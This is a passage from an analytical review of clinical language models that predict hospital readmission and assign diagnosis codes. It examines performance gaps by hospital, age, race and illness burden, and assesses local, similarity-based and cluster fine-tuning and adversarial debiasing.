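| Above 60 | 64.75 | 32.06 | 0.22 | 20.0 | 79,858 |
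| White | 72.68 | 30.06 | 0.22 | 14.4 | 89,273 |
| Black | 71.71 | 33.10 | 0.21 | 15.8 | 19,207 |
| Asian | 76.56 | 33.84 | 0.19 | 23.0 (probably 13) | 16,592 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 81.27 | 34.03 | 0.24 | 7.2 | 1,068 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 57.82 | 8.96 | 0.42 | 9.2 | 704 |
| Race unknown | 75.10 | 31.23 | 0.22 | 14.0 | 34,929 |
| Few other illnesses | 74.76 | 24.46 | 0.25 | 9.4 | 110,258 |
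| Moderate | 66.86 | 33.69 | 0.22 | 20.3 | 21,830 |
| Many | 61.43 | 37.93 | 0.20 | 27.1 | 25,160 |
| Most severe | 58.08 | 43.25 | 0.19 | 33.0 | 4,525 |

The last four rows sort patients by the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for chronic diseases.

The paper gives no confidence intervals and no count of test notes for any group, so the margins below are rough estimates of sampling error from Hanley and McNeil's formula. They all assume that each group had the same share of the test notes as of the fine-tuning notes. The fine-tuning notes were 80% of all notes from before July 2021, which leaves about 20,600 for the temporal test.

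### The smallest hospital

At Hospital 4, the AUC was 51.20%, and the AUPRC was exactly equal to the readmission rate. Both are what random guessing would produce. The calibration error of 0.42 means that predicted risks were off by 42 points on average, and most of them must have been too high. Only 14% of patients returned, so a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have been off by just 14 points. (This assumes that the team measured the error on the predicted risk of readmission, as is usual for a risk score.)

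In the random test, the same model had an AUC of 70.90% at Hospital 4, about the same as the 71.20% at Hospital 3. The near-total failure therefore appeared only with the newer notes. Something may have changed at Hospital 4 in 2021, such as the template for admission notes or the kind of patient it admitted. Testing on new patients may also have contributed, because some patients in the random test probably had other notes in the training data. But that applies to every hospital, and at Hospital 3 the AUC fell by only 1.3 points between the two tests. Hospital 3 had only about 1,000 more fine-tuning notes than Hospital 4, so a small number of training notes does not explain the difference by itself.

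The small number of notes in the test is another possible cause. Hospital 4 would have supplied about 440 notes to the temporal test, about 63 of them followed by readmission. With that many notes, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way for the AUC and about 11 points for the difference between the two tests, so a fall of 20 points would be unlikely to occur by chance. But if the hospital supplied only 100 notes, the margin for the difference would be about 18 points, and chance could account for most of the fall.

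### Age and other illnesses

The gap of 16 points between patients above 60 and those aged 18 to 35 is about four times its margin of error. A lack of examples cannot explain it, because the model was fine-tuned on more notes from patients above 60, both readmitted and not, than from any other age group. These patients accounted for 79,858 of the 161,773 fine-tuning notes, or 49%, and because they are readmitted more often, for about 69% of the notes followed by a readmission.

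Case mix is a more plausible cause. AUC also fell steadily, from 74.76% to 58.08%, as patients had more chronic illnesses. Patients grouped by number of illnesses are much more alike, so AUC would fall somewhat in the sicker groups even if the risk estimates were perfect. Calibration error was about the same in patients over 60 as in the other age groups, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because an error of around 0.2 is poor for every group.

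Models that use no text show the same pattern. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* (2022) tested models built from coded health records on OpenSAFELY, an English research platform. Among people under 70, the fullest model had an AUC of 0.89 for women and 0.93 for men. Among older people, in a different test period, its AUC was 0.78 for women and 0.76 for men. This gap cannot be due to a weakness specific to language models or to New York's hospitals.

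Case mix may not be the only cause. Riley and colleagues suggest that the heart disease score QRISK2 may do worse in older populations partly because risk factors have weaker effects there. For ClinicLLM, this would mean that the same words in a note are less predictive of whether an 80-year-old will return than of whether a 30-year-old will. Separating this effect from case mix would require the spread of predicted risks and a calibration curve for each age group, and the paper includes neither.

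The differences by type of insurance probably reflect age as well. AUC was 65.15% for patients with government insurance and 76.43% for those with private insurance, a much wider gap than the one between Black and White patients. Government insurance includes Medicare, the US programme for people aged 65 and over, and the readmission rate in that group was almost the same as for patients above 60. Comparing insurance types within each age group would show how much of the gap remains.

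The AUPRC rose from 24.46% for patients with few other illnesses to 43.25% for the most severely ill, and Rahman and colleagues infer from this that the model is comparatively good at identifying true readmissions among the sickest. But random guessing would also score higher in that group, because a third of those patients are readmitted. Dividing the AUPRC by the readmission rate gives 2.6 for patients with few other illnesses and 1.3 for the most severely ill. By this rough correction, the model improves least on guessing for the sickest patients, which is consistent with the AUC.

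### A one-point difference between Black and White patients

The AUC was 71.71% for Black patients and 72.68% for White patients. With about 2,400 test notes on Black patients and 11,400 on White patients, the 95% margin for the difference is about 3.4 points. The result is compatible with anything from a four-point disadvantage for Black patients to a small advantage.

The other two measures do not point to a disadvantage for Black patients either. Calibration error was 0.21 for Black patients and 0.22 for White patients. AUPRC was higher for Black patients (33.10% against 30.06%), but so was their readmission rate. AUPRC divided by the readmission rate was 2.1 for both groups.

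Rahman and colleagues nonetheless list Black patients among the groups for whom the model generalises poorly, along with older and severely ill patients. Their figures give little support for treating a one-point gap like a 16-point gap. Hospitals still have reason to check the model's errors for Black patients, because the paper does not report missed readmissions or false alarms by race.

The two smallest racial groups had the most extreme results, with the highest AUC for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and the lowest for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The test probably included about 10 readmissions in the first group and 8 in the second, which gives margins of error of roughly 16 and 22 points either way. These results are therefore almost no help in judging how well the model works for either group.

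The published 23% readmission rate for Asian patients looks like a misprint. The rates for the four hospitals imply that about 14.3% of all fine-tuning notes were followed by readmission, and the rates by race match that overall rate only if the figure for Asian patients is about 13%. Rahman and colleagues mention the high rate when they describe the model's good result for Asian patients. If the rate was about 13%, it was ordinary, and the model still ranked Asian patients more accurately than it ranked White or Black patients.

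### Equal samples from two hospitals

To test whether the number of notes explains the differences between hospitals, the team fine-tuned models on equal-sized samples of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, repeating this five times for each sample size. AUC rose steeply between 100 and 1,000 notes and more slowly after 10,000. At equal sample sizes, the model did better at Hospital 1 in both the random and the temporal test. At Hospital 2, more notes did not consistently raise the AUC in the temporal test.

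Rahman and colleagues conclude that sample size matters but does not fully explain the differences. The experiment supports this, with two reservations. First, it equalised only the fine-tuning notes, while Hospital 1 had supplied more than three times as many pretraining notes as Hospital 2. Second, the spread between the five repeats was nearly zero, but it reflects only which notes the team drew for training. The choice of test patients adds a margin of about 2.4 points, which is larger than the 1.6-point difference between the two hospitals with global fine-tuning.

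The team did not repeat the test with Hospital 4, where the gap was 15 times as large. The curves for the two big hospitals suggest that a shortage of fine-tuning notes would probably not lower a model's performance to chance, because AUC rose fastest at note counts below Hospital 4's 3,451.

### How predictable each hospital's notes were

Another possible cause is unfamiliar language. Staff at a small hospital may use abbreviations and phrases that were rare in pretraining. The team tested this with perplexity, a measure of how hard the model finds it to predict a text. They hid each token of a note in turn and recorded the probability that the pretrained model gave to the correct one. If $p_i$ is that probability for token $i$ and the note has $N$ tokens, then

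$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token perfectly. A perplexity of 3 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

| Median perplexity | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
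| Temporal test | 3.07 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

Hospital 4's notes were no harder for the model to predict than the other hospitals' notes, and in the random test they had the lowest perplexity. Unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the AUC of 51.20%. Perplexity rose at every hospital in the temporal test, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to new patients whose notes were not in the pretraining data. It rose most at Hospital 4, but only to the level of the other hospitals.

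Perplexity measures what the model learned in pretraining. A model that predicts the words of a note well can still treat the wrong ones as signs of risk after fine-tuning. For example, a phrase that predicts a return to hospital in Manhattan may be a weak predictor at an orthopaedic hospital, even though both hospitals use it in the same way. The team does not report perplexity by age or race, so the test does not show whether notes on older or Black patients are harder to predict.

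### What the decision tree explains

The last test of possible causes grouped similar notes. The pretrained model turned each note into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. Software compressed each list to fewer numbers and sorted the notes into four clusters with k-means, a method that puts each item in the cluster with the nearest centre. One cluster had long notes, mostly on elderly patients with many illnesses. Another had notes of moderate length on younger, healthier patients. The third had the shortest notes, mostly on healthy adults, and the fourth had detailed notes on adults. Each cluster included notes from every hospital, and 59% to 69% of the notes in each came from Hospital 1.

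The team then trained a decision tree to predict a note's cluster from nine features: age, number of illnesses, insurance, race, borough, hospital, readmission rate, mortality rate and number of words. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as "is the patient over 65?". The three most useful features were age, number of illnesses and number of words, which Rahman and colleagues conclude are important for how well the model generalises.

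That does not follow, because the tree shows which features separate one cluster of notes from another and contains no information about the model's errors. If a hospital's notes fell into a maternity cluster and a surgery cluster, sex would separate them well even if the readmission model were equally accurate for men and women. To investigate errors, the team could have trained the tree to predict how far off the model's risk estimate was for each patient, or compared AUCs between clusters.

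Even without the clusters, the results by group link age and number of illnesses to lower AUCs. The paper reports no AUC by note length, so there is no similar evidence for length. In the clusters, the notes on elderly patients with many illnesses were long, so truncation could add to the gap by age.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for looking for causes of errors. It compares a model's errors at its original hospital with those at a new one and splits the change into two parts. One is a change in the patients, such as more people of a kind for whom the model was already inaccurate. The other is a change in outcomes, where patients with the same records return more or less often than at the original hospital. The method uses part of the data to find a subgroup with a large loss of accuracy and the rest to test whether the loss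 is real. It then tests whether a change in one or a few variables is enough to explain the loss.

Singh and colleagues applied this method to a readmission model that used 27 coded variables instead of notes. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup with 42% of the new hospital's patients. The method pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, which the two hospitals' data teams turned out to have extracted differently. After the researchers corrected this, the change in patients no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Because the fault was in the data preparation, more training data or a more diverse set of patients would not have been the right fix. A similarly ordinary fault could explain Hospital 4's result, though admission notes have no comparable list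 of variables to check.

### Fine-tuning on each hospital's own notes

Rahman and colleagues tried three alternatives to global fine-tuning. All started from the same pretrained model and used the same training settings. The temporal test gave these AUCs, in per cent:

| | Global | Local | Similar notes added | By cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 74.60 | 73.95 | Not tested | 69.99 |
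| Hospital 2 | 73.04 | 73.22 | Not tested | 66.52 |
| Hospital 3 | 69.90 | 71.57 | 67.90 | 70.27 |
| Hospital 4 | 51.20 | 57.21 | 49.98 | 50.54 |

Local fine-tuning produces four models, each trained on one hospital's notes and tested at that hospital. AUC rose 6 points at Hospital 4 and 1.7 points at Hospital 3, hardly changed at Hospital 2, and fell 0.65 points at Hospital 1. The paper's abstract lists the Hospital 4 gain as 11.74% because the team divides each change by the original AUC. The gap between the best and worst hospitals shrank from 23 points to 17.

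The local model for Hospital 4 was still poor after the gain. Its 95% interval, based on about 440 test notes, runs from about 49% to 65%, so the model may be no better than guessing. Calibration improved more clearly. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4, from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3 and from 0.21 to 0.12 at Hospital 1, but stayed at 0.22 at Hospital 2. Better calibration may matter more than a point or two of AUC to a nurse deciding whether a predicted risk of 30% justifies a phone call.

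A likely reason for the gain is that Hospital 4 supplied only 2% of the global fine-tuning notes. Training reduces the total error across all notes, so the model mostly learns patterns from Manhattan and Brooklyn, and Hospital 4 has too few notes to correct any that do not hold there. In NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System*, Eric Oermann, a senior researcher on both NYU projects, attributes NYUTron's need for local fine-tuning in Brooklyn to different patient populations. Unlike the Manhattan-only model in those experiments, ClinicLLM's global version had already learned from 51,545 Brooklyn notes, which may be why Brooklyn gained almost nothing from a model of its own.

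Local fine-tuning is strictly single-site training, at least in the second stage. At Hospital 4, it used only 2% of the available labelled notes and still did better than training on all four hospitals together.

Later work with more hospitals favours pooling. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used seven hospital datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. They wrote out coded events such as laboratory tests and drug orders as text, and translated Dutch and German words into English. They compared models trained on one dataset each with a single model trained on all seven. The average AUC across tasks such as predicting death and kidney injury was 0.776 for the separate models and 0.788 for the pooled one. Pooling improved the results for every dataset, including the smallest.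 Two models that used codes or a fixed list of variables instead of text did slightly worse after pooling.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Hur and colleagues used drug and test records, which probably vary less in style than doctors' prose. They also chose the best version of the pooled model for each dataset using patients from that dataset, so the pooled model was partly adjusted to local data. ClinicLLM's large gain from local fine-tuning occurred at one hospital with a few hundred test notes. At the other three hospitals, the choice of fine-tuning made a difference of less than 2 points. Hur and colleagues report no results by age or race, so we can't tell from their study whether pooling narrowed any gap between patient groups.

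### Adding similar notes from other hospitals

The second remedy tried to give the small hospitals more examples by borrowing notes that resembled theirs. The pretrained model turned every note into an embedding, and the team measured how alike two notes were by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

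A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. To set a similarity threshold for each hospital, the team took patients with several admissions and averaged the similarity between notes on the same person. The thresholds were 0.94 for Hospital 3 and 0.92 for Hospital 4. The team kept the notes above the threshold and used them to fine-tune a model for each hospital.

In the random test, this raised the AUC from 71.20% to 75.10% at Hospital 3 and from 70.90% to 74.82% at Hospital 4. In the temporal test, which is closer to real use, it lowered the AUC by 2 points at Hospital 3 and 1.2 points at Hospital 4.

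The similarity thresholds let through 103,657 notes for Hospital 3 and 107,286 for Hospital 4, each about two-thirds of the global fine-tuning set. At most 3% of the notes for Hospital 4's model came from Hospital 4, so the model was close to a global model trained without the least similar third of the notes. Raising the threshold above 0.98 did not help, because it left so few notes that none ended in readmission, and the model had no examples of readmitted patients to learn from.

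Two patients with very similar admission notes can also have different chances of readmission because one hospital arranges home visits after discharge and the other does not. Embeddings of the notes would not capture that difference.

As Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, more training data usually improves a model, but data from a different source also shifts it towards patients unlike those it will serve. This shift can outweigh the benefit of more data and reduce accuracy overall or in the worst-served group.

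Rahman and colleagues did not check how borrowed notes affect racial groups. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) made a similar check using coded intensive care records, without notes, from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its own patients, added 1,000 from one other hospital and measured the change in accuracy by race. At one hospital, every addition raised accuracy for White and Black patients, but nearly every addition lowered it for patients of other races. For Black patients, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy by 4.2% on average, the median choice raised it by 0.6%, and the worst lowered it by 4.1%.

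Tan and colleagues then looked for a way to pick a good source in advance. Added data tended to help when it brought the share of patients predicted to have the outcome closer to the true share in the group in question. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts far too many deaths must be wrong about many patients. The number and share of patients from that group did not predict the benefit, and neither did the similarity between the two hospitals' patients, measured by training a classifier to tell them apart.

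Chance accounts for some of the variation in these results. Each test used 400 patients, and in several of the hospitals under 5% of patients were Black, so a few patients could move the figure by several points. Picking the best and worst of many noisy results also exaggerates the range. Even so, the lack of any link with similarity is consistent with the results at NYU's two small hospitals.

Jiang and colleagues have since enlarged the fine-tuning data in a different way. They fine-tuned Lang1 on several tasks at once, such as predicting readmission, death and length of stay, which adds labels without adding another hospital's patients. Training on some tasks improved results on others. Whether this approach helps small hospitals or particular groups of patients is an open question.

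### Fine-tuning by cluster

The third remedy was to fine-tune a separate model on each of the four clusters of similar notes. One model, for example, specialised in elderly patients with many illnesses, and another in younger and healthier people. AUC fell by 4.6 points at Hospital 1, 6.5 at Hospital 2 and 0.7 at Hospital 4. Only Hospital 3 gained, by 0.4 points. Rahman and colleagues suggest that it gained because a relatively large share of its notes came from the two healthier clusters, which may be easier to predict.

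Part of the decline may come from the scoring. The team calculated the global model's AUC over all of a hospital's patients, but for the cluster models they calculated an AUC within each of the four clusters and averaged them, weighted by the number of notes. This average leaves out comparisons between patients in different clusters, which are often easy, like those between departments. The score would probably have fallen even if every patient's predicted risk had stayed the same. A fair comparison would calculate the global model's AUC within the same clusters. Calibration error, which does not depend on comparing patients, also rose at the three largest hospitals, for example from 0.21 to 0.26 at Hospital 1. This suggests the cluster models really were worse, though perhaps by less than the AUCs imply.

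### Effects on patient groups

Rahman and colleagues scored all three kinds of fine-tuning by hospital only, so their effect on the gaps by age, race and number of illnesses is unknown. A gain at Hospital 4, the smallest, could hardly close those gaps, because it supplied only 2% of the notes. Local fine-tuning at Hospital 1 could matter more. A model trained only on Manhattan's notes might be better or worse than the global model for patients above 60, and an overall change of 0.65 points could hide either result.

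The team had the local and global models and the test patients' age and race. Comparing the models' AUCs by group would have been one of the first direct tests of whether fine-tuning on one hospital's records widens the gaps.

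## Early audits of models trained on Boston hospital notes

Several years before NYUTron, researchers had found performance gaps in models trained on hospital notes. Much of this work used MIMIC-III, the intensive care records from Boston's Beth Israel hospital. Two studies, from 2019 and 2020, reported gaps by gender, insurance and ethnicity. Some of these gaps largely reflect how common the outcome was in each group. Neither study was designed to test whether training on one hospital's notes had caused the gaps.

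### Intensive care and psychiatric notes

In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) compared prediction errors by race, gender and type of insurance, which they used as a rough indicator of socioeconomic status. They used notes from 25,879 intensive care stays of more than 48 hours in Boston to predict death in hospital, and 4,214 notes on 3,202 psychiatric patients at an unnamed New England hospital to predict readmission within 30 days.

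The models were logistic regressions, not language models. The team counted how often the 5,000 most common words appeared in each note, giving more weight to words that few notes contain. The regression then added up a weight for each word and converted the total into a probability. The team trained on 80% of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. For each group, they calculated the error rate, the share of patients for whom the yes/no prediction was wrong.

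The intensive care model had an AUC of 0.84, or 0.85 when the team added age, race, gender and insurance. Psychiatric readmission was harder to predict. The article shows the error rates by group only in charts, but it describes their direction and significance:

| | Death in intensive care | Psychiatric readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Higher error for women, significant | Higher error for women, not significant |
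| Insurance | Higher error for public insurance, significant | Higher error for private insurance, significant |
| Race | Significant differences in an earlier study of the same notes | Highest error for Black patients, not significant |

The psychiatric data set was much smaller, so the lack of a significant difference by race or gender is weak evidence that there was none.

The insurance gap changed direction between the two settings, with error rates highest for publicly insured patients in intensive care and for privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital. Chen and colleagues suggest that notes give better predictions for patients who use a type of care more regularly, but they name these same groups as examples, which doesn't fit the high error rates. A simpler explanation is that error rates tend to rise with the frequency of the outcome. Publicly insured patients died more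 often in intensive care, and privately insured patients returned more often to the psychiatric hospital.

Differences in death rates alone can produce large gaps in a model's error between groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports that in the Boston data, 10.3% of Hispanic patients died in hospital, compared with 10.9% of Black patients, 13.4% of White patients, 14.2% of Asian patients and 18.4% of patients in the "other" category. A model that predicted survival for everyone would have these same error rates, with a gap of about eight points between Hispanic and "other" patients. The study's actual model, a logistic regression on word counts, also had its lowest error for Hispanic patients and its highest for "other" patients. Death rates don't fully explain the differences in error, because error differed markedly between Black and Hispanic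 patients, who died at similar rates.

Error rates also depended on the illness. The 2018 study used software to sort the words in the notes into 50 topics and estimated error rates by race for each. The error rate for notes about cancer was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients, while for notes about diseased arteries it was 5% and 10%. An overall error rate for each racial group combines these opposite gaps and also depends on how common each illness is in the group. In the 2019 study, the topic of kidney problems was about four times as prominent in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes.

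### A fill-in-the-blank test

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) similarly audited a language model. They started from SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers, and continued its pretraining on the notes in MIMIC-III.

The paper opens with SciBERT completing a sentence about where a patient who became violent was sent. The model filled in "hospital" when the sentence described the patient as White or Caucasian, and "prison" when it described the patient as Black, African or African American. SciBERT had not yet been trained on any of the Boston notes, so this association did not come from them.

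To measure such associations with gender, the team wrote template sentences in the style of real notes. One describes a 50-year-old with a history of heroin addiction and leaves a blank for a word such as "man" or "woman". The test has three steps:

1. Record the probability $p$ that the model gives to the gender word when the sentence mentions heroin addiction.
2. Hide the illness as well and record the new probability, $p_{\text{prior}}$. This shows how much the model favours the word regardless of the illness.
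3. Calculate the score, $\log(p / p_{\text{prior}})$.

A positive score means that mentioning the illness makes the word more likely. The team repeated this for 2,048 sentences about addiction. In SciBERT, the scores for male and female words did not differ significantly. After pretraining on the Boston notes, the average score was 0.021 for male words and −0.515 for female words. Mentioning addiction therefore cut the probability of a female word by about 40% and barely changed that of a male word.

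The tests covered eight topics, including diabetes, HIV and "do not resuscitate" orders. The difference was significant for two topics in SciBERT and for seven after the additional pretraining. These results are probably less certain than the tests suggest, because many of the sentences differ only in an age or an abbreviation and are not independent evidence.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned the notes' associations between gender and illness. For most topics, the model favoured the gender with more patients. For example, it favoured male words for addiction, and men made up 57% of the patients whose notes mentioned addiction. But it also favoured male words for mental illness, where slightly more of the patients were women. Later audits found other mismatches. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu,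 Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) found gender associations in a clinical BERT model that conflict with the medical literature. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) found that 21 of 32 significant associations went against the word frequencies in the notes, so a model's associations do not simply copy its training hospital's records.

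### Gaps on 57 prediction tasks

An association between words does not necessarily lead to worse predictions, so Zhang and colleagues tested predictions on 57 yes/no tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 covered 25 groups of diseases, plus "any acute", "any chronic" and "any disease", each predicted once from all of a patient's selected notes and once from a single early note. The disease labels came from billing codes.

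For each task, the team kept the language model's parameters fixed and trained a small network on its output, the patient's age and three illness severity scores. They split long notes into chunks and combined the predictions, so the results depend less on the 512-token limit than NYUTron's do.

The team compared groups on three measures. The recall gap is the difference in true positive rates. The specificity gap is the difference in the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged. The parity gap is the difference in the share of all patients flagged. Equalized odds requires the recall and specificity gaps to be zero. The team prioritized recall because they considered a missed illness worse than a false alarm.

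The table gives the number of tasks with a significant gap. The percentage in brackets is the share of those tasks in which the named group had the higher value.

| Group | Recall | Recall, corrected for multiple tests | Specificity | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 (62%) | 6 (direction unclear) | 20 (80%) | 25 (36%) |
| English speakers | 7 (29%) | 1 (100%) | 9 (89%) | 17 (12%) |
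| White | 4 (75%) | 0 | 12 (17%) | 22 (82%) |
| Black | 5 (20%) | 2 (0%) | 11 (18%) | 18 (72%) |
| Hispanic | 7 (0%) | 7 (0%) | 20 (100%) | 18 (0%) |
| Asian | 8 (62%) | 6 (50%) | 8 (50%) | 7 (100%) |
| Other ethnicity | 10 (0%) | 10 (0%) | 9 (100%) | 8 (0%) |
| Medicare | 33 (85%) | 35 (83%) | 48 (6%) | 51 (92%) |
| Private insurance | 15 (7%) | 12 (8%) | 40 (98%) | 41 (2%) |
| Medicaid | 20 (20%) | 19 (16%) | 30 (83%) | 31 (19%) |

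With 57 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would be significant by chance alone. The correction for multiple tests allows for this. It removed all four recall gaps for White patients and three of the five for Black patients, but none of those for Hispanic patients. (For Medicare the count rose from 33 to 35, which a correction cannot do by itself, so the two columns must rest on slightly different tests.)

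The recall results only partly support the abstract's claim that the gaps often favour the majority group in gender, language, ethnicity and insurance. Non-English speakers had higher recall in five of the seven tasks with a significant language gap, and only one language gap remained significant after the correction. Six gender gaps remained significant, but the paper's figures for which sex they favour are inconsistent. The clearest disadvantage by ethnicity was for Hispanic patients and those in the "other" category, who had lower recall in every task with a significant gap. The two gaps that remained for Black patients were also to their disadvantage.

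Because there were more than two ethnic groups, the team compared each one with whichever other group differed from it most. This method reveals the worst disparity, but it also tends to pick out groups whose results are extreme by chance.

The most widespread difference is by insurance, and it probably reflects age, because most Medicare patients are 65 or over. In most tasks the model flagged a larger share of Medicare patients, found a larger share of those with the disease and raised more false alarms among those without it. Using a single threshold for all patients has this effect when most diseases are more common in one group, so recall can be higher for older patients even though NYUTron and ClinicLLM had lower AUCs for them. Zhang and colleagues do not report AUC by group, so it is unclear whether their model also ranked older patients less accurately.

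The number of tasks with a significant gap is a poor measure of how large the gaps are, because significance also depends on how many patients are in each group. Zhang's team estimated their margins of error by resampling the test patients, which does not capture differences between training runs. Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) studied those differences on MIMIC-III in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers* and found that results for a group varied substantially between runs with similar overall accuracy. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small pilot of newer systems, clinical AI agents. Repeating an identical prompt changed 5 of 24 results, while four of the five changes to the patient's demographic description each altered fewer than that.

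### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the gaps with adversarial debiasing. The idea is that a model cannot treat groups differently if its internal representation of a note contains no information about the patient's group. For gender, the training works as follows:

1. BERT processes two passages with some words blanked out and produces an internal representation of them, $h$.
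2. As in ordinary pretraining, BERT predicts the missing words and whether the second passage follows the first.
3. Two small additional networks, called discriminators, receive $h$ and try to predict the gender of the patient in each passage.
4. The training procedure adjusts the discriminators to make their predictions more accurate.
5. It adjusts BERT in the opposite direction, so that $h$ becomes less useful for predicting gender, while still rewarding BERT for predicting the text correctly.

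These steps repeat throughout pretraining. The total error to minimise is

$$L = L_{\text{adv}}(a_1(J(h)), z_1) + L_{\text{adv}}(a_2(J(h)), z_2) + L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{NS}}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the discriminators, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the patients' true genders, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the error on missing words and $L_{\text{NS}}$ is the error on the order of the passages. The function $J$ produces the reversal in step 5. It passes $h$ to the discriminators unchanged, but when training works backwards to find how to change BERT's parameters, $J$ multiplies the result by $-\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on hiding gender. The team used $\lambda = 1$.

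The method had little effect. The number of tasks with a significant gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9 for recall, but stayed at 20 for specificity and 25 for the share flagged. Accuracy was similar on most tasks, with exceptions such as disorders of the heart's electrical conduction, where the AUPRC for predictions from all notes fell from 39% to 27%.

The team also trained separate versions to hide language, ethnicity and insurance. Before correction for multiple tests, the number of tasks with a significant recall gap stayed at 7 for language, rose from 5 to 7 for Black patients and from 33 to 34 for Medicare patients. Black patients had the higher recall in one of the five tasks before debiasing and in five of the seven afterwards.

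Debiasing had a weak effect partly because BERT's representations still contained information about gender. Although BERT learned to defeat the discriminators, a new network trained on the finished representations could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 without debiasing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the discriminators were too small for a model as large as BERT, and that discriminators similar in size to BERT would be impractical. Another possible reason is that the discriminators received only the output of BERT's last layer, while the networks for the 57 tasks used the last four.

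The paper's more basic objection is that the method has the wrong goal. If the representation carries no information about gender, the model will tend to flag equal shares of men and women, which is inappropriate when a disease is more common in one sex. In the Boston data, about 38% of men and 26% of women had coronary artery disease. (The paper's table gives these figures under swapped headings, as its overall rate of 32.7% shows.) Flagging equal shares would mean missing more men with the disease, raising more false alarms among women, or both.

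Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest applying the method during fine-tuning, when the true diagnoses are available and the aim can be equal recall instead. However, Pfohl (2020) found in a large study of clinical prediction models that penalties for group differences lowered accuracy and introduced differences in calibration between groups. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the study by Amir's group found no significant improvement from bias mitigation once it took several training runs into account.

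### Looking for causes within one hospital

Some possible causes can be separated without data from a second hospital. The 2018 study by Chen and colleagues divides each group's average error into noise $N$, bias $B$ and variance $V$. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible use of the notes. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error from using a type of model too simple for the real pattern, and variance is the error from having learned from one limited sample of patients. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

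$$\Gamma = \left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

Each term calls for a different remedy. More training notes reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Reducing a difference in noise requires new information about the patients. Without that information, a model can close the gap only by making worse predictions for some of them. In the Boston data, some differences between racial groups narrowed as the team added training notes. But for cancer patients, the team estimated that more notes would not help, and recommended adding laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

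Researchers who use only Beth Israel's records can vary the number of notes, the type of model and the information in it, but not the hospital. If doctors there wrote less detailed notes about Hispanic patients than doctors elsewhere, a model trained on those notes might miss more of these patients' illnesses because of this local habit. A test in Boston would give the same result if notes about Hispanic patients were less detailed at every American hospital, but then adding other hospitals' notes would not solve the problem.

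The psychiatric notes in the 2019 study came from a different collection. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a separate model on each collection, and the patients, the outcome and the number of notes all differed. Any of these differences could explain why the insurance gap reversed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the collection itself.

Zhang's group acknowledges that it did not try to separate the effects of unbalanced data, poor data quality and social bias in health care. The group had SciBERT both before and after pretraining on the Boston notes, and it compared the two on the fill-in-the-blank test. However, the paper reports the 57 prediction tasks only for the versions pretrained on those notes. Running the tasks with the original SciBERT as well would have shown whether pretraining on one hospital's notes widened, narrowed or did not change the gaps in prediction.

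## Assigning diagnosis codes: when older patients score better or worse depending on the measure

Hospitals label each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which they use for billing and statistics. People choose the codes by reading the notes, which is slow, so developers train clinical language models to do it. These models score better for older patients on some standard measures and worse on others, even when the model and the notes are the same.

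Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The collection has 331,794 summaries on 145,915 adult patients. The team kept the 100 most frequent codes, each of which applies to between 2% and 39% of notes, and set aside a tenth of the data for testing. ClinicalBERT and GatorTron accepted 512 tokens of each note, and Clinical Longformer accepted 4,096. All three models had MIMIC notes in their pretraining data, and the team tested them on patients from the Boston hospital where those notes were written, so a move to an unfamiliar hospital cannot explain the gaps.

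### Three verdicts on one model

GatorTron's results by age, in per cent, were:

| Age | Share of data | Exact match | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
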